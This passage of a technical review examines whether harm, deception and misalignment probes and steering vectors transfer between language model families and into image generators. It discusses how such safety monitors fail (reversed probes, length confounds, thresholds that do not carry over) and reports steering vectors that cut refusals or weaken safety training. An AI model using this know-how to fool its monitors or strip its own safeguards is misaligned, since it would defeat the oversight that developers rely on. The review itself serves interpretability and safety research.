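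u·(m_unsafe − m_safe) = |u| |m_unsafe − m_safe| cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and the model's own mapped direction. When the cosine is positive, unsafe prompts must score higher on average. An AUROC of 0.235 is therefore surprising, but there are at least three ways it could happen.

First, a few extreme scores can determine the average. Suppose every safe prompt scores 1, four unsafe prompts score 0, and a fifth unsafe prompt scores 10. The unsafe average is 2, higher than the safe average of 1, but the AUROC is 0.2.

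Second, the guarantee holds only for the prompts used to compute the means. Suppose a model's own direction is (1, 0) and the shared axis is (0.7, 0.7), so their cosine is about 0.7. If new unsafe prompts differ from new safe ones by (1, −2) on average, they score 1 higher than the safe ones along the model's own direction. Along the shared axis, the difference is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7, so the unsafe prompts score lower. The note doesn't mention separate test prompts, so we can't tell whether this problem applies.

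The third possibility is that the maps do not match. The note moved directions into the reference model as one would move a steering vector. If it then scored embeddings in a way that was inconsistent with this, one could infer little about the ranking from the cosine.

A reversal can occur within a single model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports results for probes trained on different kinds of lying in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on lies told where the model was expected to lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. Training on varied examples might therefore prevent some of the reversals between models.

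### Rotations fitted on neutral text

Alpman and Altun provide the strongest evidence so far that harm probes transfer between families. They tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and used it to map a difference-of-means direction from the first model to the second. They fixed the layer in advance at 60% of each model's depth, which avoids the problem with Kim and Han's choice of layer.

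| Task | Own direction | From one model | Averaged over other families | Labels needed to match one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (HH-RLHF) | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 19 |
| Unsafe or safe prompt (XSTest) | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.976 | 4 or fewer |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.865 | 0.806 | 0.821 | 21 |
| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 57 |

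The first three columns of numbers are median AUROCs. The direction used for XSTest came from a different dataset, JailbreakBench, so this tests transfer to new data as well as to a new model. In the 18 pairs that involved Llama or OLMo, the carried directions kept 99% of above-chance performance on HH-RLHF and 96.5% on XSTest.

The last column shows how many labelled examples a new probe in the target model would need to match the carried direction. For XSTest, four or fewer would be enough. Transfer therefore saves much less labelling than one might expect from the high AUROCs, and Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original examples are available. They see transfer as useful mainly when those examples have been deleted or cannot be shared.

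These results also show why we shouldn't rely on cosines to judge transfer. On MATH-500, the carried direction kept about 95% of above-chance performance, even though its cosine with the target's own direction was about 0.13.

A map can fit neutral text better and still transfer the direction less well. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression explained 66% of the variance in held-out sentences, compared with 41% for a rotation with the best overall scale, but regression's average AUROC was lower, at 0.870 compared with 0.891. Regression reduces its errors by shrinking directions along which neutral text hardly varies, whereas a rotation doesn't shrink any direction that the sentences cover. Here, regression shrank the quarter of directions with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. If some of the information about harm lies in the low-variance directions,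 regression will lose much of it.

When Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with the same number of more varied ones, drawn from prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages, the median AUROC on a dataset of prompt injections rose from 0.78 to 0.89. The median hardly changed on the four tasks in the table.

### Properties of the text and behaviour of the model

In all these tasks, the correct label is the same whichever model processes the text. Alpman and Altun also tried to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, where the correct label depends on the model. With difference-of-means directions, the AUROC fell from 0.78 for the target model's own direction to 0.71 for one carried over from another model. With trained logistic probes, it fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Pairs of models agreed on the label for only 78% of prompts, so even a direction that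 carried over perfectly would have lost some accuracy.

The same should be true of a direction that predicts refusals, because developers train their models to refuse different things.

Bakker and Louizos studied a case in between, training probes to predict whether a model's own replies were safe, as labeled by Llama Guard. They represented each reply by the angles between its hidden states, taken from all layers at once, and those of 600 anchor prompts. They trained the probes on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and used only those six to choose which probe to apply to three models from other families. The table gives AUROCs, with a question-answering task for comparison.

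| Target | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat | Correct answers to trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six original models, each held out in turn | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 | 0.902 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 | 0.936 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 | 0.944 |

Probes trained on the six models themselves, in the same coordinates, had AUROCs of 0.949 on BeaverTails and 0.875 on Toxic-chat. Transfer was therefore fairly good within the original group and mixed outside it. The BeaverTails results for the three new models are very uncertain because only 1.0 to 4.8% of their replies were unsafe, or about 2 to 10 of the 200 test replies, compared with around 20 on Toxic-chat.

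Transfer was worse when the dataset changed as well as the model. Within the original six, a probe trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.651 when tested on Toxic-chat in a different model. The reverse transfer reached 0.796.

### Is Gemma really an exception?

Gemma did badly in Kim and Han's study and in Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, but it did well when researchers fitted a map. In Alpman and Altun's tests of Gemma-4-12B on XSTest, directions carried over from other models had a median AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.982 for the model's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker's mapped probes also worked well in every pairing of their three models, which included Gemma-3-12B.

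This suggests that the problem lies partly in anchor coordinates. If a few directions dominate Gemma's hidden states, they will also dominate the cosines between those states and the anchors, hiding smaller differences. Kim and Han's ten-way classifier, which predicts a prompt's behaviour category, gave roughly the results we would expect from such a distortion. In Gemma, it correctly identified 87% of the refusal prompts and 56% of the science prompts, but at most 7% of any other kind.

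Gemma contains the information needed. A probe trained on Gemma alone had an average AUROC of 0.922 in Mistral, only slightly below the 0.938 to 0.951 for probes trained on each of the other models alone.

But the comparison is indirect. Alpman and Altun tried both methods on Gemma 4 models, but they report the anchor-coordinate results only as medians over many pairs, which don't show whether Gemma did worse than the other families. Kim and Han used Gemma 2, so newer Gemma models may be more like the other families. Murphy and Brostow also found Gemma 3 to be an outlier without using anchor prompts. Fitting a rotation to Kim and Han's Gemma 2 embeddings would be a simple way to find out.

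### Truth and deception

Truthfulness probes transfer less completely than harm probes. Alpman and Altun's directions kept about 87% of their above-chance performance on TruthfulQA in the 18 pairs with Llama or OLMo. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, the AUROC on the two-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 0.891 to 0.731. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on those questions. Probes trained on every other model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although its own probe worked well.

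The high trivia scores should be read with some caution for the same reason. The probes predicted which option was correct from the hidden state just before the model answered. The six models chose the right option for 87% of two-choice MMLU questions and 96% of two-choice SciQ questions. A probe that detected only which letter the model was about to give would therefore score well without representing truth.

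In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether a deception probe transfers between three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). Each model answered 24 factual questions honestly and then falsely, as part of a role play. In coordinates based on 48 anchors, probes trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.933. Nyoma also collected lies from a bluffing game. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other kind in a new model had an average AUROC of 0.821 over both directions of transfer.

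However, the prompts for lies were longer than the honest prompts. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The padding moved Phi-3's embeddings much more than the other models', so either the original result depended on length or the padding itself caused the failure. All the lies were also ones the models had been told to tell, or encouraged to tell to win a game.

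### Thresholds do not carry over

A direction can rank texts well in another model family and still need a new threshold, as with fine-tuned versions of one model. The note on unsafe axes found no single threshold that worked for all its models.

Changing the dataset seems to cause at least as much trouble as changing the model. Alpman and Altun set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied them to the safe prompts in XSTest. The directions carried over from other models flagged 31% of these, and the target models' own directions flagged 27%. Tsatsos also found that thresholds did not transfer between datasets, and that probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

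Harmless examples from the new setting are again enough to reset the threshold. When Alpman and Altun set it using half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, about 5% of the other half were flagged, as intended. At that rate, the transferred directions caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the target models' own directions. This gap is wider than the difference in AUROC (0.966 versus 0.980).

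## Steering one text model with another's direction

A probe can work in a new model merely because its scores correlate with the labels there. Steering is a stricter test because the transferred vector has to change what the new model does. Comparing its effect with that of the new model's own vector shows how much of the effect transferred. We also need a comparison with a random vector of the same length, because adding any large enough vector disrupts a model, and that disruption alone may stop the behavior the researchers are counting.

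Vectors carried over from another model usually do well in the first comparison. Few studies include the second comparison, and the vectors failed it in one that did, a study of four model families.

### Maps fitted on the direction's own examples

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, in both directions for each pair. They tested eleven concepts. Four are harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, and the other seven include refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For those seven, the examples are two-choice questions, each paired with both answers, and the vector is the average difference between the embeddings of the two versions.

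For each concept, the researchers fitted a linear map by least squares on that concept's examples and used it to carry the vector from the source model to the target. The carried vectors moved the measured behaviour in the intended direction in 96 of 108 comparisons. On the two-choice questions, the target's own vector raised the probability of the matching answer by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for carried vectors. Across the 42 combinations of concept and model pair, results with the carried vector and the target's own vector differed by 0.4 points on average and by at most 2.1.

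This agreement is suspiciously close, and the way the maps were fitted probably explains it. Each concept has at most 1,000 pairs of examples, or 2,000 texts, while the hidden states have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. A linear map can usually fit so few texts exactly. When it does, it also sends each class average to the target's class average, so the carried vector is the target's own vector.

For example, suppose the source model gives a safe text the embedding (1, 0) and an unsafe text (0, 1), while the target gives them (2, 5) and (1, 1). This map fits both texts exactly:

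W = [2 1; 5 1]

W maps the source's direction, (1, −1), to (1, 4), which is the same as the target's own direction, (2, 5) − (1, 1). The transfer would have looked perfect even if the source embeddings had been random numbers.

Shuffling the target's embeddings within each class before fitting the map would expose the problem. The paired source and target embeddings would no longer come from the same texts, but a map that fit them exactly would still transfer the direction perfectly, because shuffling within a class does not change its average.

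In their second, more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the map on examples of one concept and used it to transfer the vector for another. The table gives the average change from the unsteered model, calculated from their results.

| Behaviour | Target's own vector | Carried, map from the same concept | Carried, map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven two-choice concepts (percentage points) | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
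| Refusal only, two-choice (percentage points) | 7.5 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Happiness in written replies (0–10 scale) | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Fear in written replies (0–10 scale) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Most of the steering effect carried over on the two-choice questions, which is evidence of transfer between families, although the examples for all seven concepts share a format. The effect was much weaker in written replies, where harmfulness vectors taken from another model weakened safety training about as much as a model's own vectors if the map between the models was built from the same concept, and about half as much if it was built from a different one. Comparisons on written replies are also less exact, because Huang and colleagues chose the steering strength by hand for each combination of models.

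The two-choice result for refusal is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse in its own words. Each model's own refusal vector made it more likely to pick the answer that expressed a refusal, but slightly lowered the refusal score GPT-4o mini gave its written replies, for instance from 2.84 to 2.22 in Qwen2.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the fitted map with a random matrix. The models then chose the target answer about half the time, as if they were guessing. But the matrix norms in the paper suggest that the random entries had a variance of about 1. Such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer, which would probably break any model. The control shows that the map matters, but not what a random vector of the right length would do.

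In a third experiment, a harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B had a larger effect on Qwen2-7B than on the smaller model. Huang and colleagues call this weak-to-strong transfer. However, the map between the models was again derived from examples of the same concept, so the direction may have come from the larger model.

### Affine maps between two sizes of Gemma

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, avoided this problem by fitting their map on general text. They named the hypothesis described earlier and limited it to models that share training data and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They tested it on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, so their results concern transfer between sizes, not between families.

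Bello and colleagues first searched each model for a layer where steering refusal worked, then fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant vector) between those layers. For the base models, they fitted the map on ten million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. For the chat models, a third of the text was conversations with chatbots. They did not deliberately include harmful examples in the fitting text, but such examples did influence the choice of layers.

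Refusal vectors transferred either way between the models reduced refusals about as much as the target model's own vectors did. Each point on the curves averages only 15 replies, and the experiment did not include a random vector. GPT-4.1 graded the replies for harmlessness rather than refusal because, when asked whether the model had refused, it always answered "no".

They then compared the two kinds of vector on 13 sets of two-choice questions about topics such as corrigibility, narcissism and short-term rewards. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer when steered with its own vector and when steered with the vector from the 2B model. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across topics.

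These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Both sets of preferences come from the same model answering the same questions, and some questions have more obvious answers than others, so the preferences would correlate even if the transferred vector did nothing. At a steering strength of zero, the two sets are identical and the correlation is exactly 1. The average shift in preference caused by each vector would be a better measure.

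They also made a small mistake when carrying the vectors over. They applied the whole affine map, Wd + b, but should have left out the constant b, which cancels when we subtract two averages. Every carried vector therefore contains b, whatever behaviour it is meant to change. Without a control, we can't tell how much b contributed to the results.

Bello and colleagues make another argument using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few feature vectors from a list of thousands. They took 16,384 feature vectors from each model and used regression to predict the 2B model's vectors from the 9B model's. The total error was about 114, which they consider low.

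It is actually about what we would expect by chance. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for these autoencoders, the 2B model's list has a total norm of √16,384 = 128. The share of its squared length that the regression left unexplained is

114² / 128² = 0.79

The 9B model's feature vectors have 3,584 coordinates. Regression on that many columns of unrelated random numbers would leave

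1 − 3,584/16,384 = 0.78

A likely reason is that the two autoencoders list their features in different orders, so feature 700 in one is unrelated to feature 700 in the other. The paper reports a much larger error for random matrices, but this could be because the random matrices contained larger numbers. The steering results are therefore the paper's main evidence for the hypothesis.

Bello and colleagues contrast their approach with the one in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), by Oozeer and colleagues. They say Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, fitted it on the data that had produced the steering vectors, and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. A nonlinear map fitted on that data could supply the target model's direction even more easily than Huang and colleagues' linear map.

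### Maps from token vectors

Lee and colleagues fit their map to the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens, so they needed no prompts. They could pair these vectors across models because models in one family share a tokenizer. As explained earlier, the vectors transform like probes, so the method works for steering only when the map is close to a rotation.

They transferred vectors for the same seven two-choice behaviours, including refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases, the larger model's answers changed with steering strength much as they did with its own vectors. They also transferred toxicity vectors between four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted them while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. This usually reduced toxicity about as much as subtracting the target model's own vector did.

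Lee and colleagues also checked what the transferred vectors represent by finding the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to them. A short-sightedness vector transferred from the 8B Llama model to the 3B one was close to "simpler" and "immediate". This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the steered output. A vector that merely disrupted the model would probably not be close to such relevant tokens. But they didn't steer with random vectors, or steer Gemma 2, the family whose token vectors agreed least.

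### Why some features transfer and others do not

Model stitching runs a text through the early layers of one model, maps the resulting hidden states into another model's hidden space, and completes the prediction with that model's later layers. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used it between models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair of models, they trained two affine maps, one in each direction, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They added a penalty for any difference between the original hidden states and those recovered by applying one map and then the other.

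The stitched models still predicted text, though less well than the better of the two originals. When the 2B Gemma model supplied the early layers and the 9B model the later ones, the prediction error was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B.

Chen and colleagues steered models to reply in another language without being asked to, and did not steer any safety behaviour. Their experiment shows clearly how the text used to fit a map limits what the map can transfer. The table gives the percentage of the 2B model's replies that were in the target language.

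| Language | 2B model's own vector | Vector carried from the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| French | 83 | 77 |
| German | 81 | 79 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 |
| Polish | 62 | 18 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 |

Over all 20 languages, the 2B model's own vectors averaged 54%, and those carried over from the other model averaged 29%. Vectors for languages more common in OpenWebText tended to transfer better. The 2B model has a usable direction for Hungarian, but a map fitted on text with little Hungarian doesn't recover it.

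The same could happen to a safety direction. If a kind of harm is rare in the text used to fit the map between the models, the transferred vector may fail even when both models represent that harm well. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that two models lack a shared direction.

Vectors carried from the 2B model to the 9B model sometimes worked much better than the 9B model's own. The carried French vector got 69% of replies in French, compared with 9% for the 9B model's own vector. This is probably because the 9B model's vector was poorly estimated or applied at the wrong strength, not because the 2B model understands French better. Measuring transfer only as a share of the effect of the target model's own vector can therefore be misleading when that vector is weak.

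To see which features transfer, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences on different topics while keeping their structure. They counted a feature as structural if it stayed active in every version, and as semantic otherwise. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Harm is mostly a matter of meaning, so its features are probably semantic, which would make their transfer harder to predict.

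Steering chat models to follow formatting instructions worked less well than steering the language of base models. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they took the vectors at the last token of the prompt. The hidden state there depends on the chat template's markers, which OpenWebText does not contain. Many safety directions come from the same position, so the data used to fit a map for them should probably include text in chat format.

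### Emergent misalignment in four families

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) fine-tuned small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. Syed then computed each model's average embedding on 115 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took the difference.

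The abstract reports that subtracting this direction reduced "code spillover by 21–51 points". Those reductions came from steering each model with a direction re-extracted from that same model. The points are replies out of 115, so the reductions correspond to 18 to 44 percentage points. A reply counts as spillover if it contains code, harmful or not, or refers to insecure programming, and 15 of the 115 prompts are themselves about coding.

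To test transfer, Syed fitted a ridge regression between each pair of models on the same 115 prompts and used it to map directions from one model to the other. The table shows how many fewer replies contained code after steering at the best strength. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the effect of steering each model with its own direction.

| Direction from | Effect size in source | Steering Qwen | Steering Gemma | Steering Llama | Steering Ministral |
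|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.5 | 38 | 0 | 46 | 25 |
| Gemma | 614.4 | 43 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| Llama | 18.6 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Ministral | 24.0 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 38 |

Six of the 12 carried directions reduced spillover by 13 to 46 replies. Gemma's direction did slightly better in Qwen than Qwen's own. But Syed also steered with random vectors of the same length, and in all six cases they had at least half the effect of the carried direction. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors as long as the model's own direction changed at most two replies. Gemma's own direction was borderline, failing this control with one random vector and passing with three.

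Syed concludes that carried directions influence behaviour without targeting misalignment, and describes Gemma and Qwen as good "donors" and Llama as a good receiver. Vector length may explain the results more simply. In Qwen, random vectors as long as Qwen's own direction did almost nothing, but random vectors as long as the direction carried from Gemma had a large effect. The carried direction was therefore probably much longer.

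The order of the donors fits this explanation. Gemma's direction worked in three other models, Qwen's in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none, which is also their order by effect size. The effect sizes are too large to be ordinary standardised differences, because differences that large would mean the directions separated all of the embeddings, and they separated 99.6%. They may be raw distances, and so partly measure vector length. If Gemma's hidden states are on a larger scale, that would also explain why no other model's vector affected Gemma. Syed required steered replies to remain coherent, so the models did not break down, but a long random vector could still disrupt a behaviour as new as adding unrequested code.

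Repeating the experiment with all vectors scaled to the same length in each target model would test this. The results so far don't show whether the misalignment direction transfers between families.

Syed's test of detection has a similar weakness, because it used the same prompts that were used to fit the maps. On those prompts, the carried directions distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original with 72 to 93% accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs, and with 23% accuracy in the remaining pair, Qwen to Gemma. Detection accuracy also did not predict whether a direction would steer the model. Llama's direction reached 93% accuracy in Gemma but had no effect on Gemma's replies.

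In another control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code and found that the resulting direction had an effect size of 0.0 and an accuracy of 50%. Syed takes this as proof that the original direction reflects insecure code rather than fine-tuning in general. But almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states slightly, so an effect size of exactly zero may mean that the added weights were not active during the test.

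Reusing a direction directly seems to work better between versions of one model. Syed cites Soligo and colleagues (2025), who took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 and used it to remove misaligned behaviour from other versions.

### The five mapping studies compared

Only two of the five studies steer a model with a direction from a different model family. These are also the only two in which the map between models could have been fitted on text closely related to the behaviour being steered.

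| Study | Map and fitting text | Models | Crosses families? | Safety behaviour | Harmful examples in the fitting? | Random vector of equal length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Linear; examples of the same concept or another | Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 | Yes | Refusal, harmfulness | Yes, for harmfulness with its own examples | No |
| Bello and colleagues | Affine; web and chat text | Gemma 2 | No, sizes only | Refusal | No, but used to choose layers | No |
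| Chen and colleagues | Affine; web text | Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma 2 | No, sizes only | None | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear; token vectors | Llama 3, GPT-2 | No, sizes only | Refusal, toxicity | No | No |
| Syed | Ridge regression; the 115 test prompts | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Ministral 3 | Yes | Unrequested code after fine-tuning | Some prompts concern deception and manipulation | Yes, and carried vectors failed |

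The best evidence for steering across model families comes from two studies that are not in this table and did not steer refusal. Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors for character traits, and Sadeghi and Becker transferred vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. Both used maps fitted on unrelated text to carry the vectors from one model to another, and the vectors kept much of their effect.

A vector from one model should fail to steer another unless it is first mapped to the second model's coordinates. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) took a refusal vector from LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked tokens instead of adding one token at a time, and applied it unchanged to Llama-3-8B, where it had no effect. The paper concludes that the vector does not represent a safety axis common to different models. But the result would be the same if the two models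 had the same safety axis in different coordinates, so the experiment can't show whether they share one.

### Choosing the layers

Most of these studies map one layer of the source model to one layer of the target, but researchers have not agreed on how to choose the layers. Bello and colleagues mapped layer 20 of the small Gemma model to layer 20 of the large one. Chen and colleagues mapped the same layer of the small model to layer 33 of the large one, where the two sets of hidden states were most strongly correlated.

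Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) present a method called MATCHA in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. It predicts each target layer from a mixture of all the source layers, using learned weights that depend on the prompt. A small network then converts the mixture to the target's coordinates. They trained MATCHA on about a thousand general conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

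The learned weights mostly matched early layers with early layers and late with late, but each target layer used several neighbouring source layers. Allowing only one source layer worsened the predictions on every measure of retrieval, which tests whether a mapped embedding can be matched to the right original. On one measure, MATCHA scored 0.81 to 0.85, while the best fixed pairing of layers scored 0.69 to 0.76.

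Sudakov and colleagues also used MATCHA to transfer a steering intervention and a probe for hallucinations, and report that both worked better than with any other map they tried. The intervention already exists for one model, and the map converts a second model's hidden states into the first model's coordinates. If their result holds for safety directions, some of the earlier losses may be due to a poor choice of layers. But their map is more flexible than a single matrix, so a successful transfer is weaker evidence that the models have the same structure.

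### How a flexible map limits what we can infer

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) kept their map linear because a nonlinear map could force a match between two models by bending different regions of the space separately. They replaced a small "student" model's hidden state with a translated state from a larger "teacher" model processing the same question, rather than adding a fixed direction.

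The experiments covered 20 pairs of models, using questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. The method corrected 14 to 50% of the student's errors on TruthfulQA and 8.5 to 43.3% on maths problems. Each figure is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, so it is probably too high. A translated state can also contain the teacher's answer to that particular question, so correcting an error does not show that the models share a general direction for truth.

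The map's fit did not predict how well the intervention worked. The correlation between the share of variance explained and the correction rate was about −0.07. Alpman and Altun's results for probes support the same conclusion.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested how well their maps generalised. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA explained about half the variance in held-out questions from that dataset, but had an average R² of −3.83 on the maths problems. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. They interpret the maths result as evidence that truthfulness and arithmetic occupy perpendicular parts of the space. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because each map was fitted on about 570 similar questions and so could not capture directions that hardly vary among them.

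They report that rotations failed even on the original dataset, with an R² of −0.56, but their rotation allowed no scaling and no shift between the two models' averages. Either omission can make R² negative even when the rotation gets the directions right, and a steering vector doesn't need the shift. The result therefore may not contradict the successful rotations in earlier studies.

Fitting the map on text unrelated to safety, with many more texts than coordinates, makes it much less likely that the map itself supplies the direction. Shuffling the paired texts before fitting, as Armstrong and colleagues did, is also a useful check. Their shuffled maps explained none of the variance in new questions, so the maps fitted on correctly paired texts had captured an actual correspondence between the models.

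### Several directions can cause refusal

Even with a good map, successful steering doesn't prove that the transferred vector means the same thing in both models. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is at least 2, where x is how harmful a request seems and y is a general tendency to refuse. The model answers a harmless request at (0.5, 0.5), but adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) makes it refuse, even though the two vectors are perpendicular. If a map turned the source's harmfulness direction into the target's refusal direction, the refusal rate would rise just as it would after a correct transfer.

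Zhao and colleagues' experiments with harmfulness and refusal directions showed that this can happen in real models. A random vector can also have some effect, as one did in Kim and Han's anchor-based steering of Mistral.

A drop in refusals can also have several causes. The vector might make a request seem harmless to the model, suppress the wording of refusals, or disrupt the model enough that it stops refusing. Only the first would show that the models share a direction for recognising harm.

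Zhao and colleagues ask the model whether a request could cause harm, and this test could help distinguish these cases. If a harmfulness direction from another model family made the target model answer yes for a harmless request, and a random vector of the same length did not, that would be much better evidence of a shared safety direction than a change in the refusal rate.

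## Carrying a language model's safety signal into image generators and other safeguards

An image generator usually has a text encoder, a model that turns the prompt into vectors that guide the rest of the system. Mapping a chatbot's safety direction into the encoder's vector space could therefore change the images. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four image generators and one video generator. Chatbots and these encoders are the most dissimilar models between which a safety direction has been mapped so far. The mapped directions greatly reduced unsafe images, often by about as much as directions computed in the encoder itself. But the encoder also processes text, so the result is little evidence that text and images share a safety direction.

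### From pairs of prompts to an image generator

Poppi and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts covering six categories of harm, from the dataset created for *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026). Each pair has a safe and an unsafe prompt that describe nearly the same scene. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a city sidewalk at night, and the unsafe prompt replaces him with a bloodied corpse. They ran the pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen3.5-9B and subtracted the mean final-layer activation for the unsafe prompts from the mean for the safe ones.

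The researchers ran 27,000 benign texts from Wikipedia articles and photo captions through the language model and the encoder. They used 80% of the texts to fit three maps: a rotation, a ridge regression and a small neural network.

Because a fitted map can shrink a direction, the researchers kept only the direction of the mapped vector and set its length separately:

length in encoder = β × length in language model

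β is the typical distance of benign texts from their average in the encoder, divided by the same distance in the language model. If that distance is 2 in the encoder and 10 in the language model, β is 0.2, and a vector of length 5 gets length 1. Steering was weaker without this scaling. Ordinary steering then applies the scaled vector to every token in the encoder.

### Unsafe images and image quality

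The table gives the percentage of unsafe images on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. An image counts as unsafe if a nudity detector or a broader detector flags it. The number in brackets is the FID, which measures how much images made from harmless captions differ statistically from a reference set. Lower is better for both.

| Direction | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
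|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 (29.2) | 28.6 (34.5) | 38.4 (31.5) | 30.4 (31.7) |
| Random | 28.1 (31.8) | 29.9 (36.6) | 22.2 (42.1) | 17.1 (45.8) |
| Encoder's own | 8.5 (35.3) | 9.6 (43.5) | 16.3 (34.6) | 9.1 (42.1) |
| Llama, rotation | 3.8 (34.4) | 3.5 (49.1) | 8.7 (43.1) | 0.2 (73.5) |
| Llama, ridge | 11.0 (35.5) | 12.4 (42.4) | 17.1 (33.9) | 10.5 (42.2) |
| Mistral, rotation | 3.3 (48.7) | 3.7 (54.1) | 14.1 (39.7) | 0.5 (59.5) |
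| Mistral, ridge | 10.6 (37.0) | 11.8 (42.7) | 17.4 (34.8) | 10.8 (42.1) |
| Qwen3.5, rotation | 8.9 (35.9) | 8.8 (39.5) | 9.0 (40.9) | 0.5 (61.7) |
| Qwen3.5, ridge | 15.0 (32.2) | 16.1 (38.6) | 15.1 (34.8) | 10.1 (42.4) |

The largest drop in Flux1-Schnell, from 30.7% to 3.3%, came from Mistral's direction. Poppi and colleagues credit this result to Llama in the banner on their project page, but to Mistral in the paper and in the results list on the same page. Llama's direction reached 3.8% and damaged the images much less.

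Llama's rotated direction also beat the encoder's own in Flux1-Schnell, with a slightly better FID. The comparison uses only one steering strength, though, and the encoder's own direction might have done as well at a higher one. On 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a set of attacks on image generators, the encoder's own direction did better, leaving 4.0% of the images unsafe compared with 7.6% for Llama's.

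Rotations usually reduced unsafe images the most, but they often spoiled harmless ones. In Z-Image-Turbo, Llama's rotated direction left almost no unsafe images, but images made from harmless captions matched their captions less well than those made with a random vector. Some of the drop in unsafe images may occur because the images no longer match their prompts.

The ridge results are stronger evidence of a shared direction. With Llama or Mistral as the source, the carried direction achieved 85 to 96% of the reduction that the encoder's own direction achieved, with nearly the same FID. We would expect this if the two vectors were close, and computing their cosine similarity would be a simple way to check.

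The random vector did almost nothing in the Flux models, but in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo it produced 73% and 62% of the reduction from the encoder's own direction. Those two generators seem easy to disrupt, so the Flux results are better evidence.

Qwen3.5 was the weakest source for the Flux models, where its ridge directions achieved only 66 to 71% of the reduction achieved by the encoder's own direction. The figure was 95 to 105% in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, but both use Qwen encoders, so that part of the experiment tests transfer only between one developer's models.

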